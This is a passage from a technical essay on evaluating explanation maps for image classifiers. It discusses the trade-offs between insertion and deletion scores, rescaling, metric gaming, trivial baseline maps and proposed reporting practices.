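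Explanation maps have the same problem, even when the model is known exactly. With two redundant strips, no ranking achieves both the best insertion score and the best deletion score. The best insertion score, 0.955, requires the first five cells in the ranking to be one whole strip. The second strip then loses its first cell at the sixth removal at the earliest, so the deletion score is at best 0.055. The best deletion score, 0.015, requires the first two cells to come from different strips, so the insertion score can't exceed 0.945.

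Some methods already make a separate map for each metric. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem* searches for one explanation that keeps the output and another that destroys it, at each of several sizes. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) generalises this idea. Many metrics for explanations use only the input, the map and the model's predictions, so a search can look directly for the best-scoring map. Occlusion already finds that map for two metrics that measure the effect of removing single features.

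The solution doesn't carry over completely, because gaze models are checked independently against where people looked. A gaze model can turn its probabilities into the ideal map for a metric and still score badly if people looked elsewhere. In a removal test, the map and the score both come from the same network. A thorough enough search would find the best-scoring map for every image, and a benchmark of such maps would compare search algorithms. The search may also exploit unnatural images, as I-GOS did when it broke features without covering them. Testing a map with a different fill from the one used in the search is a partial check.

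Gaze probabilities also contain everything the gaze metrics need, in one number per cell. A classifier, by contrast, can give a different output for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of visible cells in a 100-cell grid, and no single map can record them all. The narrower lesson for explanations is that each map should be made to answer a stated question and judged by a metric designed for that question. Maps made for different questions shouldn't be ranked together or compared by eye.

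### A reporting practice

The next table applies these points to the two-strip example. It uses the rescaled deletion and insertion scores, with 0 for chance and 1 for the best possible order. Cells outside each marked set come after it in random order.

| Map | Cells marked | Redundant: deletion | Redundant: insertion | Jointly needed: deletion | Jointly needed: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
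| Both strips, one after the other | 10 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One strip | 5 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| One cell of each strip | 2 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Whole image | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-cell map has the best average deletion score, but the insertion scores reveal its weakness. Splitting the results by type of evidence shows where the one-strip map fails.

Rescaling makes scores comparable between images with large and small evidence, but the best possible order is usually unknown. It may also be unintuitive. With the redundant strips, for example, the complete map gets 0.82 because breaking both strips at once is quicker. An evaluation can report the raw score, the random score and the best score that any search found, and label the last an estimate so that readers can see how much the rescaled score depends on it. Images on which the best and random scores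 coincide can't distinguish maps, so an evaluation should exclude them and report how many there were.

Splitting results by evidence area and number of regions is harder on photographs, where researchers can only estimate the evidence, than on controlled images such as the six kinds proposed earlier, where the evidence is known. Researchers can group photographs by the smallest sufficient area and the number of separate sufficient sets, provided that these estimates come from a search independent of the maps under test. The groups will be rough, but they will be the same for every method. Three or four broad groups with confidence intervals are enough to reveal a method that scores well only when the evidence covers a small area.

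An evaluation should report insertion and deletion side by side, even if that leaves no single winner, because a map with good insertion and poor deletion is a sign of redundant evidence, and an average would hide it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives another reason to report scores separately. Let c be the model's confidence on the full input, s its confidence on the marked part alone and r its confidence on the rest. The paper defines sufficiency as s − c and comprehensiveness as c − r, so higher is better for both. With s = 0.6 and r = 0.3, a model with c = 0.9 gets −0.3 for sufficiency and 0.6 for comprehensiveness, while a model with c = 0.6 gets 0 and 0.3.

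The second model looks better on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness, although the two respond identically to both parts of the input. The paper uses this to inflate either score by changing a model's confidence while keeping its predictions and explanations the same. The sum of the two scores, s − r, is 0.3 for both models and can never exceed 1. This trick can't inflate the sum, but the sum no longer shows whether the marked part was sufficient or necessary. Reporting s, r and c themselves takes three numbers, but readers can compute all of these scores from them.

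A constant map, random values, an edge filter and a patch at the centre are trivial maps that serve as easy controls. Passing these controls doesn't prove that a metric is sound, since it can score all four poorly and still score a fragment of the evidence above the full evidence. A failure is more informative, as Fake-CAM showed for Average Drop. A centre patch may score well only because photographers put their subjects in the middle. The problem is then the images rather than the metric, but comparisons on those images are just as uninformative. For scores that depend on highlighted area, the random control must highlight as much area as the map it is compared with.

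Concentration belongs in its own column, next to the highlighted area and the number of regions. Adding it to the main score with a fixed weight would suit some users and not others, as the nine interviews show, and would penalise correct maps of large evidence. The argument for adding it is that people have to read the maps, and a diffuse map could otherwise get the best score. Someone who needs to choose one method can instead set a minimum level of faithfulness and take the most compact map that reaches it, so that a good concentration score cannot make up for a map's errors.
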